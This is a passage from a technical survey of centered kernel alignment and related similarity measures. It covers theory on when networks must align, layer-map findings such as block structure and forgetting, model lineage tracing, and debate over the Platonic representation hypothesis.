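Learning order accounted for part of the gap, which narrowed but did not close when the researchers trained the hard feature first. A network can also represent a hard feature in more ways, because it can build the feature from different intermediate results. When the researchers counted all the variance due to the four relevant inputs, the gap disappeared in networks that had learned the hard feature first but remained large in those that had learned both features together.

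A feature's frequency in the training data and its position in a transformer's output sequence also mattered. Some combinations of architecture, optimiser and task weakened or reversed the biases. A follow-up, *Representation biases* (2025), cites similar findings by Fel et al. in larger models trained on more natural data.

Linear CKA weights components by variance, so these biases can make the score misleadingly high or low. Suppose a layer contains two independent features, an easy one with variance 9 and a hard one with variance 1. Its CKA with a layer that lacks the hard feature is 0.994. Its CKA with a layer that has both features but with their variances swapped is only 0.22, even though a linear readout can recover both features from either layer.

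### How much the task leaves open

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, calculated how much freedom a task leaves in a simple network. The network multiplies each input by a matrix W1 to get the hidden representation, then multiplies that by W2 to get the output, with no activation function in between. Only the product W2W1 affects the output, so W2 can undo any invertible linear change to the hidden representation.

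The first layer can also pass on information irrelevant to the task if the second layer cancels it. Braun and colleagues derived formulas for all the optimal solutions. For a task about a hierarchy of items, they showed how much these solutions can vary by choosing one whose hidden embeddings formed the shape of an elephant.

Some solutions do have a fixed geometry. If a network also minimises the sum of its squared weights, the dot products between its embeddings depend only on the training data, and any two such networks differ only by a rotation or reflection. The same is true of networks that minimise the sum of their squared hidden activations and squared output weights. But these two conditions generally lead to different geometries, even when the networks compute the same function.

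For example, a network can reproduce the two features of the earlier model A by multiplying the first feature by t in the hidden layer and dividing it by t in the output layer. The sum of the squared weights is then t² + 1/t² + 2, which is 4 when t = 1 and about 102 when t = 10. The networks with t = 1 and t = 10 compute the same function, but their hidden layers differ by the tenfold stretch that lowered linear CKA to 0.714.

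Braun and colleagues found that requiring a network to be robust to noise in its weights pushes it towards a fixed geometry. Requiring good performance on new data or robustness to noisy inputs does not, because both depend only on the product W2W1. Errors in the output weights cause more output error when the hidden activations are large, and errors in the input weights cause more when the output weights are large. In the example, small random errors in the weights cause roughly 25 times as much squared error in the output when t = 10 as when t = 1.

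The researchers could also change the hidden activations of networks with ReLU units without changing their predictions. They took a network trained on MNIST handwritten digits and rearranged its hidden activations for 1,024 images to resemble a picture of two elephants. The predicted class stayed the same for every training image. They also made changes that preserved the outputs exactly, such as duplicating neurons or adding neurons with no outgoing weights. Most of these changes made accuracy fall faster when the researchers added noise to the weights.

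These results partly support the view that ordinary training limits such differences. Many studies suggest that gradient descent favours certain solutions, such as those with small weights, and Braun and colleagues say their findings are compatible with this. If so, separately trained networks would tend towards similar geometries. But they regard this tendency as a bias of the training method rather than a general principle, and their theory describes which solutions exist without addressing which of them training reaches.

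### When a hard task forces alignment

Yamins and Nayebi reach a more optimistic conclusion for networks with nonlinear units. Their theorem described earlier requires two networks to match under linear maps at two successive layers. Another requires a linear match only at the last layer compared and works backwards to the earlier layers.

Each unit in that layer computes a weighted sum of the previous layer's nonlinear outputs before applying its own activation function. If the two networks match at the later layer, their weighted sums are two ways of writing the same functions. When both networks are minimal, roughly meaning that each unit computes something the others do not, there is almost always only one way to write such a function. The terms must then match one to one, so the units of the earlier layer also match, up to scale in ReLU networks. Repeating the argument extends the match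 back through the network, a process Yamins and Nayebi call "zippering".

Hard tasks force a network of a given width to use more of its units, which leaves less room for different solutions. Yamins and Nayebi think real networks probably use a large share of their units, partly because language models keep improving as they get larger. They say a proper estimate of that share would require experiments such as pruning units or narrowing layers.

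The theorem's exceptions occupy a vanishingly small part of the space of possible weights. Training does not pick weights at random, so it might still tend towards these exceptions. Yamins and Nayebi see no immediate reason why it would, but they leave the question open.

Yamins and Nayebi also proved a version for networks that match only approximately. A mismatch can grow by some factor at each step backwards, and the guarantee depends on the square of the accumulated mismatch. If the factor is 2 at each of five steps, the squared mismatch grows 1,024-fold. They have not calculated these factors for real architectures, so it is unclear how much the theorem guarantees for deep networks.

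The counterexamples from Braun and colleagues are consistent with this theory. Linear networks have no activation function that singles out particular axes, and duplicated neurons make a network non-minimal. The two-elephant network kept the original's predicted classes but not necessarily its exact outputs, so the final layers of the two networks need not match.

Even when all the conditions hold, linear CKA can miss the alignment because it is sensitive to duplicated units, as described earlier, and to rescaled ones. For example, multiplying a ReLU unit's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten makes its activation ten times larger without changing the network's function. Yamins and Nayebi address this problem for RSA by separating each network's similarity table into a core that reflects the task and a remainder due to changes such as duplication. They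 propose removing the remainder before comparing networks, because it can dominate the raw score. They also prove analogous results for linear CKA.

High scores are more informative. Yamins and Nayebi proved that near-perfect linear CKA guarantees a good match after rotation and scaling, the kind of linear match their main theorems require.

The theory predicts that among networks that perform well on a hard task, regression scores should follow behaviour more closely than raw CKA or RSA scores do. Bo et al. found the opposite. Yamins and Nayebi reply that the theory does not apply to many of the networks in that study, because they had random filters and performed poorly. They leave a direct test to future work.

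### Similarity depends on the maps allowed

*Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* defines both functional and representational similarity in terms of usable information. This is the amount by which a representation reduces prediction error when the predictor must come from a limited set, such as all linear maps. Two representations are functionally similar for a task if neither adds usable information about the task once the other is known. They are representationally similar if the same is true when the task is to reconstruct the entire input.

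A label describes the input more coarsely than a representation does, so representational similarity guarantees functional similarity, provided that the set of allowed maps meets certain conditions. The reverse does not hold, because two image classifiers can agree on every label but discard different details of the background.

Likewise, similarity on a detailed task guarantees similarity on any coarser version of it. The researchers tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes form 20 larger groups. They fed one network's activations through a trained map into the later layers of another and measured what share of the accuracy remained. With rare exceptions, the share was at least as high for the 20 groups as for the 100 classes.

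Allowing a larger set of maps can only raise the similarity. In every pair of layers tested, similarity was highest under general linear maps, lower under rotations with scaling, and lowest under rotations alone. CKA scores closely followed the similarity under rotations with scaling (R² = 0.937). This R² comes only from fully connected networks, and the study covered only supervised vision models, so it may not apply to transformers or language models.

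The two-cube experiment shows how much the choice of maps matters. When the second cube has moved very far, linear CKA is about 0.11, but the similarity under general linear maps is 0.78. A general linear map from the moved points to the original ones can recover about 99.9 percent of the variance by discarding the direction of the move. A map from the original points to the moved ones has to predict which cube each point came from, and it recovers about 78 percent. The paper uses the lower value as the similarity.

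Similar representations are guaranteed to support exactly the same tasks only if the maps between them lose no information. A high CKA score does not ensure this, as Ding and colleagues found when they deleted principal components from BERT's representations.

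## What comparisons of layers in trained networks have found

Most published CKA scores come from comparing the layers of networks that researchers trained in the usual way or downloaded. These scores are observational, so researchers cannot tell from them alone what made two layers similar or whether the network's performance depends on the similarity. Some researchers also checked their interpretations by training a classifier on each layer, deleting layers or changing the training, so their conclusions are better supported.

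### Reading a layer map

A layer map is a grid that lists a network's layers from input to output along both sides. Each cell usually shows the CKA score for two layers as a colour, with brighter cells for higher scores. The example below uses invented scores for a five-layer network.

| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
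| 3 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

The diagonal is 1 because each layer is identical to itself, and the map is symmetric because the order of the two layers doesn't affect CKA. Layers 3, 4 and 5 form a bright square, since their scores with one another are all at least 0.94. Layers 2 and 3 are the least similar neighbours, with a score of 0.60.

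A map of two networks has one network's layers down the side and the other's along the top. It may not be symmetric, and the scores on its diagonal can be well below 1. If two networks with the same architecture have matching layers, the highest scores lie along the diagonal. If one network takes twice as many layers to reach a similar representation, the line of high scores has a different slope.

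A map's appearance depends on what the researcher counts as a layer. Many maps include the activations before and after every normalisation step and activation function, so the map of a network with a nominal depth of 164 can have 500 rows. The appearance also depends on the inputs, because those with large activations contribute most to linear CKA. A bright square may therefore reflect a small group of images rather than the whole dataset.

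### Depth, width and training data in early studies

In 2019, Kornblith and colleagues compared the layers of convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, using linear CKA with the ordinary estimator on the test images. They made one network deeper by repeating its layers two, four or eight times. Doubling the depth raised accuracy, but further repetition lowered it. In the deepest version, more than half of the layers had representations very similar to the last layer's, which suggested that these layers contributed little.

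To check this, they trained a logistic regression classifier on each layer's activations. In the shallower networks, the classifiers became steadily more accurate with depth. In the deepest network, accuracy stopped rising less than halfway through. The classifiers did not use CKA, so their accuracy is independent evidence that the later layers had stopped improving the representation.

Residual networks, or ResNets, showed no such problem. These networks group their layers into blocks and add each block's input to its output. This produced a grid pattern on a map of ResNet-62, in which activations taken after the additions resembled one another but activations inside the blocks did not. The pattern arises because each addition carries the previous representation forward. Later studies also found it in other ResNets and in vision transformers.

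Maps between networks of different depths suggested that the extra layers of a deeper network fit between those of a shallower one. *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* later supported this for larger ResNets without the block structure described below, in which layers at the same proportion of the total depth roughly corresponded.

Kornblith and colleagues also found that separately trained networks became more alike as they became wider. CKA approached 1, levelling off at smaller widths for early layers than for later ones. Morcos and colleagues had seen the same trend with CCA. Chance agreement also rises with width, but it probably doesn't explain scores near 1. However, very large networks can develop layers that differ greatly between training runs.

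The training data mattered mainly in later layers. Networks trained on CIFAR-10 and networks trained on CIFAR-100 had similar early layers but different later ones, on test images from either dataset. Both kinds were much less similar to untrained networks. Davari and colleagues later found high similarity scores between the early layers of trained and untrained networks, so it is unclear how much of the early agreement comes from training.

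A more detailed comparison produced the finding, mentioned earlier, that two CIFAR-10 networks share about ten directions in the final pooling layer. Let u be an eigenvector of the first network's kernel matrix XXᵀ. Multiplying u by XXᵀ changes only its length. Kornblith and colleagues instead multiplied u by the second network's matrix YYᵀ and measured the result's length and its angle from u. The shared directions are those on which the two matrices had similar effects. Confirming that the number of shared directions depends on the number of classes would require repeating the analysis with different numbers of classes.

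### Block structure and the images behind it

*Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?* extended these maps to ResNets up to 164 layers deep or ten times the standard width. The researchers trained each network ten times and used debiased HSIC on batches of 256 CIFAR-10 test images. As depth or width increased, a large bright square, which they called block structure, appeared in the maps, mostly in the last two of the networks' three stages. Its size and position varied between training runs, but it appeared in all of them.

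Block structure depended on a network's size relative to its training set. Narrower networks developed it too when trained on fewer images. It also appeared in networks without residual connections.

The layers inside the square were very similar to one another but very different from the corresponding layers in another training run. In smaller networks, maps comparing layers between runs looked much like maps comparing layers within a run. Inside the square, a single principal component accounted for a large share of the variance in each layer, and this component was nearly the same from layer to layer. Removing it from the activations almost eliminated the square.

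The formula for CKA in terms of principal components shows how one component can produce both results. Suppose that in each of two layers, one component accounts for half the variance and ten equal components account for the other half. If the layers share only the large component, CKA is 0.25 / 0.275 = 0.91. If they share all ten small components but not the large one, CKA is 0.025 / 0.275 = 0.09.

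The researchers then tested whether the layers in the square were redundant. Linear classifiers trained on each layer improved little from one end of the square to the other. Deleting blocks from the middle stage, while keeping the residual connections, hardly affected test accuracy in networks with block structure but did affect it in networks without that structure. They suggested that similar layers might be candidates for compression.

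Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022), in *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, traced the large component to a small group of images whose values on it were orders of magnitude higher than those of most images. These dominant images looked alike. They had blue backgrounds in one training run of ResNet-164 and white ones in another, which explains why the square did not match between runs.

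When the researchers left the most dominant 10 percent of the images out of the comparison, the square disappeared in all three runs they examined. In one run, leaving out 1 percent was enough. So few images can have this effect because each image's contribution to the variance grows with its squared distance from the mean. If 1 percent of the embeddings are shifted in one direction by 20 times the typical length of an embedding, that direction accounts for about 80 percent of the variance. RBF and cosine kernels gave weaker squares, which also disappeared without the dominant images.

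To find out what the network was responding to, Nguyen and colleagues filled whole images with the colour of one corner pixel from a dominant image. These plain images produced even larger activations than the originals. A network whose dominant images had blue backgrounds responded strongly to plain blue but not to plain white, while another responded strongly to plain white but not to plain blue. Leaving out images changes only the measurement, but randomly altering the colours of the training images changes the network, and this reduced the block structure.

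The map also did not show some changes during training. In a ResNet-110 trained for 300 epochs (passes through the training data), some of the structure was visible after the first epoch, and the map changed little after epoch 20. But the dominant images kept changing, and during the first half of training the layers in the square were quite different from those of the finished network. Two maps can therefore look the same even when the underlying representations differ.

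Networks can reach good accuracy without block structure. Nguyen and colleagues added a penalty to training whenever one component held more than 20 percent of a layer's variance. This removed the block structure without lowering accuracy, and slightly raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 and with small training sets. Shake-Shake regularisation, which randomly mixes the outputs of parallel branches, also removed it, and starting from a pretrained network made it weaker. All three methods made separately trained networks more similar. They caution that such changes to training can have other effects, so the gains in accuracy may not come from removing the block structure.

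A bright square in the original maps therefore shows that the same images dominate a series of layers, but it shows little about how those layers represent the other images. The results on deleting blocks still stand because those experiments measured accuracy directly. The 2022 study covered large networks trained on small image datasets, and Nguyen and colleagues said that language models would need separate work.

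### Vision transformers and later architectures

A vision transformer divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch, plus one for a class token that it uses to classify the image. Its attention heads can combine information from patches anywhere in the image, whereas an early convolutional layer combines only neighbouring positions. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) compared four vision transformers with two ResNets, mainly using models trained on JFT-300M, a very large image dataset. It estimated CKA with debiased HSIC on small batches.

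The transformers had fairly uniform maps, with high similarity scores even between early and late layers. The ResNets had distinct stages, with lower scores between early and late ones. When the two architectures were compared, the lower half of the ResNet's 60 layers resembled roughly the first quarter of the transformer's, and the upper half resembled about the next third. The transformer's last third resembled no part of the ResNet, which the researchers attribute to those layers' processing of the class token.

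Raghu and colleagues looked for the cause of the difference in early layers by measuring how far across the image each attention head reached, averaged over 5,000 images. Even the lowest layers had a mixture of heads that focused nearby and heads that covered the whole image. The outputs of the most local heads were the most similar to early ResNet layers, and CKA fell steadily as they chose heads with a wider reach. They call this an interventional test, but it only changes which of a trained network's heads they compare. It shows that reach and similarity are correlated, but not what would happen if training restricted the heads' reach.

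Transformers have the same kind of additions as ResNets, called skip connections. To test the uniform map more directly, the researchers trained new transformers, each with the skip connections removed from a different block. In each model, the layers before the altered block had little similarity to those after it, so the skip connections are needed for the uniform map. Removing them from a middle block also lowered performance by 4 percent.

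Recent architectures do not fit neatly into the same two types. *Norm or Direction?* (2026) compares VMamba, a vision model that passes information along sequences of image patches, with MambaOut, a related design without that mechanism. The two models' early stages had high CKA scores with each other. VMamba's final stage had low scores with both MambaOut and VMamba's earlier blocks, while MambaOut's layers stayed similar to one another throughout.

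The researchers also compared each model trained to classify images with a version fine-tuned to outline objects. VMamba's final stage differed greatly between the two versions, but MambaOut's did not. The maps show where the change occurred but not why. Given the work on block structure, it would be useful to check whether the low similarity scores remain when the inputs with the largest activations are left out.

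### Which layers change when a network forgets

Networks trained on one task and then another often lose much of their accuracy on the first, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. In *Anatomy of Catastrophic Forgetting*, Ramasesh, Dyer and Raghu (2020) used CKA to find where in the network this happens. They trained networks on five classes of CIFAR-10 and then on the other five, with a separate output layer for each task. In another experiment, the categories stayed the same but the kinds of images in them changed. Across three families of convolutional networks, the early layers changed little during the second task, while the later layers changed considerably.

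Two experiments confirmed that changes in the later layers cause forgetting when a network is trained on one task and then another. Freezing the first few layers during the second task had little effect on how well the network learned it. After the second task, restoring the last few layers to their earlier weights recovered much more accuracy on the first task than restoring the same number of early layers. The second experiment is the stronger evidence because it reverses the changes and measures accuracy on the first task.

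Penalising changes to weights that mattered for the first task and mixing examples from that task into later training are two common remedies for forgetting, and both made the later layers more stable. However, Ramasesh and colleagues give an example in which the later layers change by an arbitrarily large amount without any drop in performance on the first task. A low CKA score between a network before and after further training is therefore not enough by itself to conclude that the network has forgotten anything.

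They also used a kernel to explain why some pairs of tasks cause more forgetting than others. Suppose that only the output layer changes during the second task. One training step then changes the output for an old input x by

Δf(x) = −η Σ Θ(x, x′) ∂L/∂f(x′)

The sum runs over the new training inputs x′, η is the step size, and ∂L/∂f(x′) is the derivative of the error on x′ with respect to the network's output. The kernel Θ(x, x′) is the dot product of the features of x and x′. If the old and new inputs have orthogonal features, every Θ(x, x′) is zero and the outputs on the old inputs do not change. If the two tasks are identical, the outputs change but performance on the old task does not drop. Forgetting should therefore be worst when the tasks are moderately similar, and it was in experiments that gradually mixed old and new images.

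*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) compared two ways of teaching a language model a new task. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to reproduce answers from an outside source. In reinforcement learning, it generates its own answers, and training makes the successful ones more likely. The experiments mainly used a Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters, trained on mathematics, science questions or the use of software tools. At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning preserved more of the model's earlier abilities.

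In one study, researchers gave random Wikipedia paragraphs to the original model and to fine-tuned versions that had reached similar accuracy. They measured similarity with CKNNA, a version of CKA that uses only pairs of inputs that are near neighbours in both models. Similarity to the original was 0.94 after reinforcement learning and 0.56 after supervised fine-tuning. The paragraphs were unrelated to the new task, so the difference reflects more than how the models handled the training material.

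The comparison does not show that the change in representations caused the forgetting. Shenfeld and colleagues tested possible predictors of forgetting in a small network trained to classify digits and clothing and then trained further on digits alone. The best predictor was the KL divergence on the new task, which measures how far a model's output probabilities have moved from the original's. It explained 96 percent of the variation in forgetting, compared with 52 to 55 percent for the distances between old and new activations. In the language models, the KL divergence explained 71 percent.

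Those distances compared activations neuron by neuron, which is possible because a fine-tuned network starts with the original's weights. They are not CKA scores, so the result does not show how well CKA would predict forgetting. When the researchers trained the small network by supervised learning on labels chosen to minimize the KL divergence, it forgot less than the network trained by reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to cause less forgetting because it tends to keep the outputs close to the original's.

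### Tracing a language model to its source

Fine-tuned models can be similar enough to their originals to reveal where they came from. Developers sometimes claim to have trained a model from scratch when they have modified someone else's. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *REEF*, proposed checking such claims with linear CKA. They gave Llama-2-7b and other models the same 200 inputs from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers. The average CKA score with Llama-2-7b across layers was 0.96 for models derived from it and 0.24 for unrelated ones.

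One layer was enough to separate the two groups, so most of the tests used layer 18. The table compares the CKA scores for that layer with the cosine similarity of the models' weights.

| Model derived from Llama-2-7b | Change | Cosine between weights | Linear CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-1.5-7b | 370 million tokens of further training | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Chinese-llama-2-7b | 13 billion tokens | 0.013 | 0.997 |
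| Code-llama-7b | 500 billion tokens | 0.011 | 0.995 |
| Llemma-7b | 700 billion tokens | 0.010 | 0.996 |
| Sheared-llama-1.3b | Reduced from 4,096 features to 2,048, then retrained | 0 | 0.968 |

Reordering a model's features also made the weight comparison fail, but CKA stayed at exactly 1, as its definition guarantees. Two models with Llama's architecture but different training data scored low against Llama-2-7b, so the method was not simply detecting the architecture.

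The scores of unrelated models fell as Zhang and colleagues increased the number of inputs from 10 to 1,000. They infer that unrelated models need more inputs for an accurate comparison. The bias of ordinary CKA explains this, because it inflates scores when there are few inputs. If both models have an effective dimension of 20, chance alone gives a score of about 0.10 with 200 inputs and 0.02 with 1,000. Debiased CKA should therefore separate related from unrelated models more clearly. The gap between their scores also varied with the dataset, from about 0.8 on TruthfulQA to 0.5 on ToxiGen, a dataset for detecting hate speech.

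In *RL's Razor*, similarity fell to 0.56 after much less supervised fine-tuning, but the two studies used different models, inputs and measures, so their scores can't be compared directly. Linear CKA can stay near 1 when fine-tuning preserves a few large components, even if it rearranges the nearest neighbours that determine CKNNA. Recalculating the scores without the largest components would show whether this explains the difference.

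A developer might try to hide a model's origin by training it to score low on similarity to the original. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned a model with an objective that pushed its representations away from the original's, which made the model unusable. They conclude that developers cannot evade the test this way. But Davari and colleagues substantially changed the layer maps of image networks with little loss of accuracy, so one failed objective is weak evidence that others would fail too.

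A recent test shows that recognising a model's family is easier than identifying its exact parent. Zeng, Chen and Wu (2026), in *Beyond QA Matching*, collected 22 models with documented parents and ranked up to 19 candidate parents for each. REEF placed the true parent first for 15 models and among the top three for 21. The wrong candidates included the model's siblings and more distant ancestors, which may score almost as high as the parent.

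Zeng and colleagues were testing their own method, which identified all 22 parents. It makes small changes to multiple-choice questions and compares how the models' answer probabilities shift, so it needs access to those probabilities but not to the models' internal activations. REEF was the best of the earlier methods they tested. A high CKA score is therefore good evidence that two models are related, but weaker evidence that one came directly from the other.

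CKA is less suited to checking unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge from a model. Suppose the knowledge occupies one component with 1 percent of the variance, in a layer whose effective dimension is 20. By the approximation from Cloos and colleagues, replacing that component with noise would lower linear CKA only to 0.998. A high score between the layer before and after unlearning therefore doesn't show that the knowledge survived, and a low score may come from other changes to the representations. More direct checks are to train a classifier to recover the knowledge from the activations, or to measure how quickly the model relearns it.

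### Averaging over generated tokens

Comparisons of language models also depend on which tokens' activations represent the input. In the comparison of captions and images described earlier, Wang and colleagues asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scene in each caption and recorded its final-layer activations for 128 generated tokens. The image embeddings came from the vision model DINOv2. Before calculating debiased CKA, they clipped extreme feature values and scaled every embedding to length 1, which prevents a few inputs with large activations from dominating the score.

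The average over the generated tokens scored 0.410, higher than any single token. The average over the prompt's tokens scored only 0.184, even though the prompt contained the caption. This was no better than the best individual prompt tokens, probably because early tokens in a prompt cannot draw on later ones. Averages over generated tokens also did better in separate tests of retrieval, ranking and clustering, so the advantage does not depend on CKA alone.

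Averaging can affect CKA even for unrelated inputs, as the shuffled control described earlier showed. To see whether this explained the gain, the researchers added random noise to the average embeddings 100 times. The original average scored higher than the noisy versions when captions and images were correctly paired, but not when the pairs were shuffled. Reducing noise therefore does not fully explain why averaging helps.

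The score also changed as the model wrote, rising when the text moved from general remarks to recalled facts about the subject. The researchers tested this by turning off the model's reasoning mode and starting each answer with "Let me recall what I know". The score rose sharply at this phrase, even though it was the same for every caption and so gave no information about any particular scene. This shows that the phrase changed the model's representations, but not that the model was recalling anything in the human sense.

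The pattern depended on which model processed the text, and it disappeared when Qwen3 processed text generated by another model, OLMo3. Averaging over more of that text first raised Qwen3's score and then lowered it. The researchers suggest that some statements in the text conflicted with what Qwen3 had learned. For example, the text placed a Dublin power station in Canada.

Middle layers matched the images best for prompt tokens, while late layers did well for generated tokens. Comparing two models only at their final layers, using only prompt tokens, can therefore understate how similar they are. Averaging over layers was no better than using the best single layer.

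## Whether larger models converge on the same representation

The early layer comparisons found that networks trained on the same images tend to become more alike as they get wider. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the much broader claim that networks with different training data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on "a shared statistical model of reality". The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, in which prisoners know the world only from shadows on a wall. In this analogy, images and sentences are the shadows, and larger models trained on either supposedly recover more of the world that produced both.

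### Comparing images with captions

A vision model and a language model take different inputs, so Huh and colleagues compared them using 1,024 Wikipedia images and their captions, from a dataset called WIT. Row i of X is the vision model's embedding of image i, and row i of Y is the language model's embedding of caption i. K then contains the similarities between images and L the similarities between captions, and any of the usual measures can compare the two matrices. The score is high if images that are close together in the vision model have captions that are close together in the language model.

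CKA showed only a very weak trend in their first attempts, even between models of the same kind. They considered it too strict for their purpose, since it also depends on exactly how similar two unrelated things are, such as an orange and Bill Gates. They used the mutual nearest-neighbour score instead. For each pair i, let N_X(i) be the k images nearest to image i, and N_Y(i) the k captions nearest to caption i. The score is the average share of neighbours that appear on both lists:

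score = (1/n) Σᵢ |N_X(i) ∩ N_Y(i)| / k

Unrelated models score k/(n − 1) on average, or about 0.01 with k = 10 and n = 1,024, however long their embeddings are.

Huh and colleagues also defined a blend of the two measures, centered kernel nearest-neighbour alignment (CKNNA). Let α(i, j) be 1 if j is among the k nearest neighbours of i in both models, and 0 otherwise. Then

A(K, L) = Σᵢⱼ α(i, j) K̄ᵢⱼ L̄ᵢⱼ

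CKNNA = A(K, L) / √(A(K, K) · A(L, L))

where K̄ and L̄ are the centered kernel matrices. If k covers the whole dataset, this is CKA without the diagonal entries. If every kernel value is replaced by 1, A(K, L) counts the shared neighbours and A(K, K) and A(L, L) both equal nk, so the ratio is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. The trend that Huh and colleagues were looking for became clearer as they reduced k.

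### The reported trend and its proposed causes

For each pair of language and vision models, Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one with every layer of the other and kept the highest similarity score. A language model's score with vision models rose roughly linearly with its ability to predict web text. Better vision models also had higher scores with language models. Among 78 vision models, those that solved more of 19 test tasks had representations more similar to one another.

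The scores for images and captions reached only 0.16, so fewer than two of the ten neighbours matched on average. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap is noise or a major difference between the models.

Huh and colleagues proposed three causes of convergence. First, the more tasks a representation must support, the fewer representations will work, so training on more tasks leaves less room for differences. They note that Cao and Yamins had already named this idea the contravariance principle. Second, larger models are more likely to be able to express the best representation, if there is one. Third, deep networks tend to find simple solutions, and Huh and colleagues suggest that this tendency grows with size.

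They also described an idealised world in which convergence would be exact. Suppose a model learns to tell observations that occur close together in time from observations paired at random. Under certain conditions, the dot product of its embeddings of a and b becomes

log [P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b))] + constant

where P(a, b) is the probability that a and b occur together. If every event produces exactly one image and exactly one sentence, and no two events share either, these probabilities are the same for images as for sentences. The two kernel matrices then differ only by a constant. Centering removes it, so linear CKA would be 1.

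Real images and sentences do not meet this condition. A photograph has many possible captions, and Huh and colleagues give "I believe in the freedom of speech" as a sentence that is hard to convey in an image. They expect agreement to be limited by how much information the two inputs share. In a preliminary test, more detailed captions raised the score.

### What remains after calibration

Gröger, Wen and Brbić repeated the comparison in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, using the shuffling procedure described earlier to correct for width and for choosing the best of many layer pairs. They used 1,024 pairs from WIT, three families of language models and five of vision models, making 204 model pairs. The ratio of features to inputs ranged from 0.19 to 8, so chance alone could produce very different CKA scores. For each measure, they correlated the score with the language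 model's capability before and after calibration.

| Measure | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| RBF CKA | 0.83 | 0.35 |
| Debiased CKA | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Procrustes (12 language and 4 vision models) | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| CKNNA, k = 10 | 0.87 | 0.87 |

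The high correlation for raw CKA is consistent with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw, because a correlation measures how consistently a score rises, not how far. After calibration, CKA was still above chance for all 204 pairs, so the vision and language models did share some global structure. But CKA no longer rose systematically with model size, so most of the evidence that this structure grows with capability disappeared.

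The same pattern appeared when the researchers compared four sizes of the video model VideoMAE with the same language models on 1,024 clips. Calibrated CKA showed no trend. The neighbour score rose with the language model's capability, but only for the two largest video models. The smaller ones seemed to limit agreement regardless of the language model. The comparison followed the method of *Dynamic Reflections* (2025), which had found that giving vision models more video frames raised their agreement with text. Averaging an image model's embeddings over several frames gave a neighbour score of about 0.22, and a later version of VideoMAE scored higher.

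Based on these results, Gröger and colleagues proposed the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, that models are converging on shared local neighbourhoods. They describe it as a refinement of the Platonic hypothesis because it is a weaker claim. If two models had the same full geometry, every input would have the same neighbours in both, but models can share neighbours without sharing the full geometry. This reasoning applies to an exact match, whereas a high CKA score does not guarantee shared neighbours, since a few large components can determine the score.

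They also concluded that the models agree on which inputs are close together but not on how close. They based this on RBF CKA with a very small bandwidth, which depends on exact distances between near neighbours and showed no agreement after calibration. However, the raw scores at that bandwidth were close to 1. As explained earlier, this happens when both kernel matrices are nearly the identity, and the test could then hardly have detected agreement. At larger bandwidths agreement was significant, though it stopped rising with model size. The finding about distances is therefore less secure than the finding about neighbours.

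There is no known scale for how much similarity counts as convergence, so the researchers report only whether there is evidence for it. Their guarantees also require that the inputs be interchangeable when shuffled. They leave open why models would converge in their neighbourhoods but not in their global geometry.

### Objections to the calibrated result

Shi, Han and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plato to Aristotle* that the trend in CKA can disappear because of how the calibration treats the maximum over layers. The calibration formula shows one way this could happen. Suppose a small model's best layer pair scores 0.5 and has a chance threshold of 0.1, but another layer pair has a threshold of 0.4. Calibrating the best pair alone gives (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.9 = 0.44. Calibrating the maximum uses a threshold of at least 0.4, which gives at most 0.17. Now suppose that in a larger model the best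 pair scores 0.6 with the same threshold of 0.1, while the other pair's threshold rises to 0.5. The first method gives 0.56 and the second at most 0.20, so the increase almost disappears when the maximum is calibrated.

The correction for choosing among layers is still necessary, but it can hide a real trend when the layers' chance scores differ greatly. Shi and colleagues conclude that the question of global convergence is still open. They also point out that neighbour overlap is one of the weaker forms of agreement, while the Platonic hypothesis predicts one of the strongest.

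*What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that CKA and the neighbour score differ in two ways, so comparing their results cannot show which difference matters. CKA is global and depends on the sizes of the similarities, while the neighbour score is local and depends only on their order. The paper tests order and distance at both the global and local scales, and argues for "structure over geometry", meaning that relations among inputs converge more than distances do.

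### Broad categories and fine distinctions

With only 1,024 images, an input's nearest neighbours may not be very similar to it. For a photograph of a car, the ten nearest images might include every other vehicle in the sample. Two models can then agree on the neighbours because the sample has no better candidates.

In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this by searching for neighbours in much larger collections. With k = 10, the score between the vision model DINOv2 and the language model OpenLLaMA fell from 0.135 for 1,024 pairs to 0.008 for 15 million. Models that both processed images or both processed text still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections, so a larger collection does not always push the score close to zero.

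Chance agreement also falls as the collection grows. By the formula above, a score of 0.008 among 15 million items is about 12,000 times the chance level, while the original score was about 14 times chance. Koepke and colleagues reply that identical representations would agree at every level of detail, so a low score is not evidence of convergence even when it is many times the chance level. They also found that most of the matches they inspected in the larger collections were near-duplicates that their filtering had missed.

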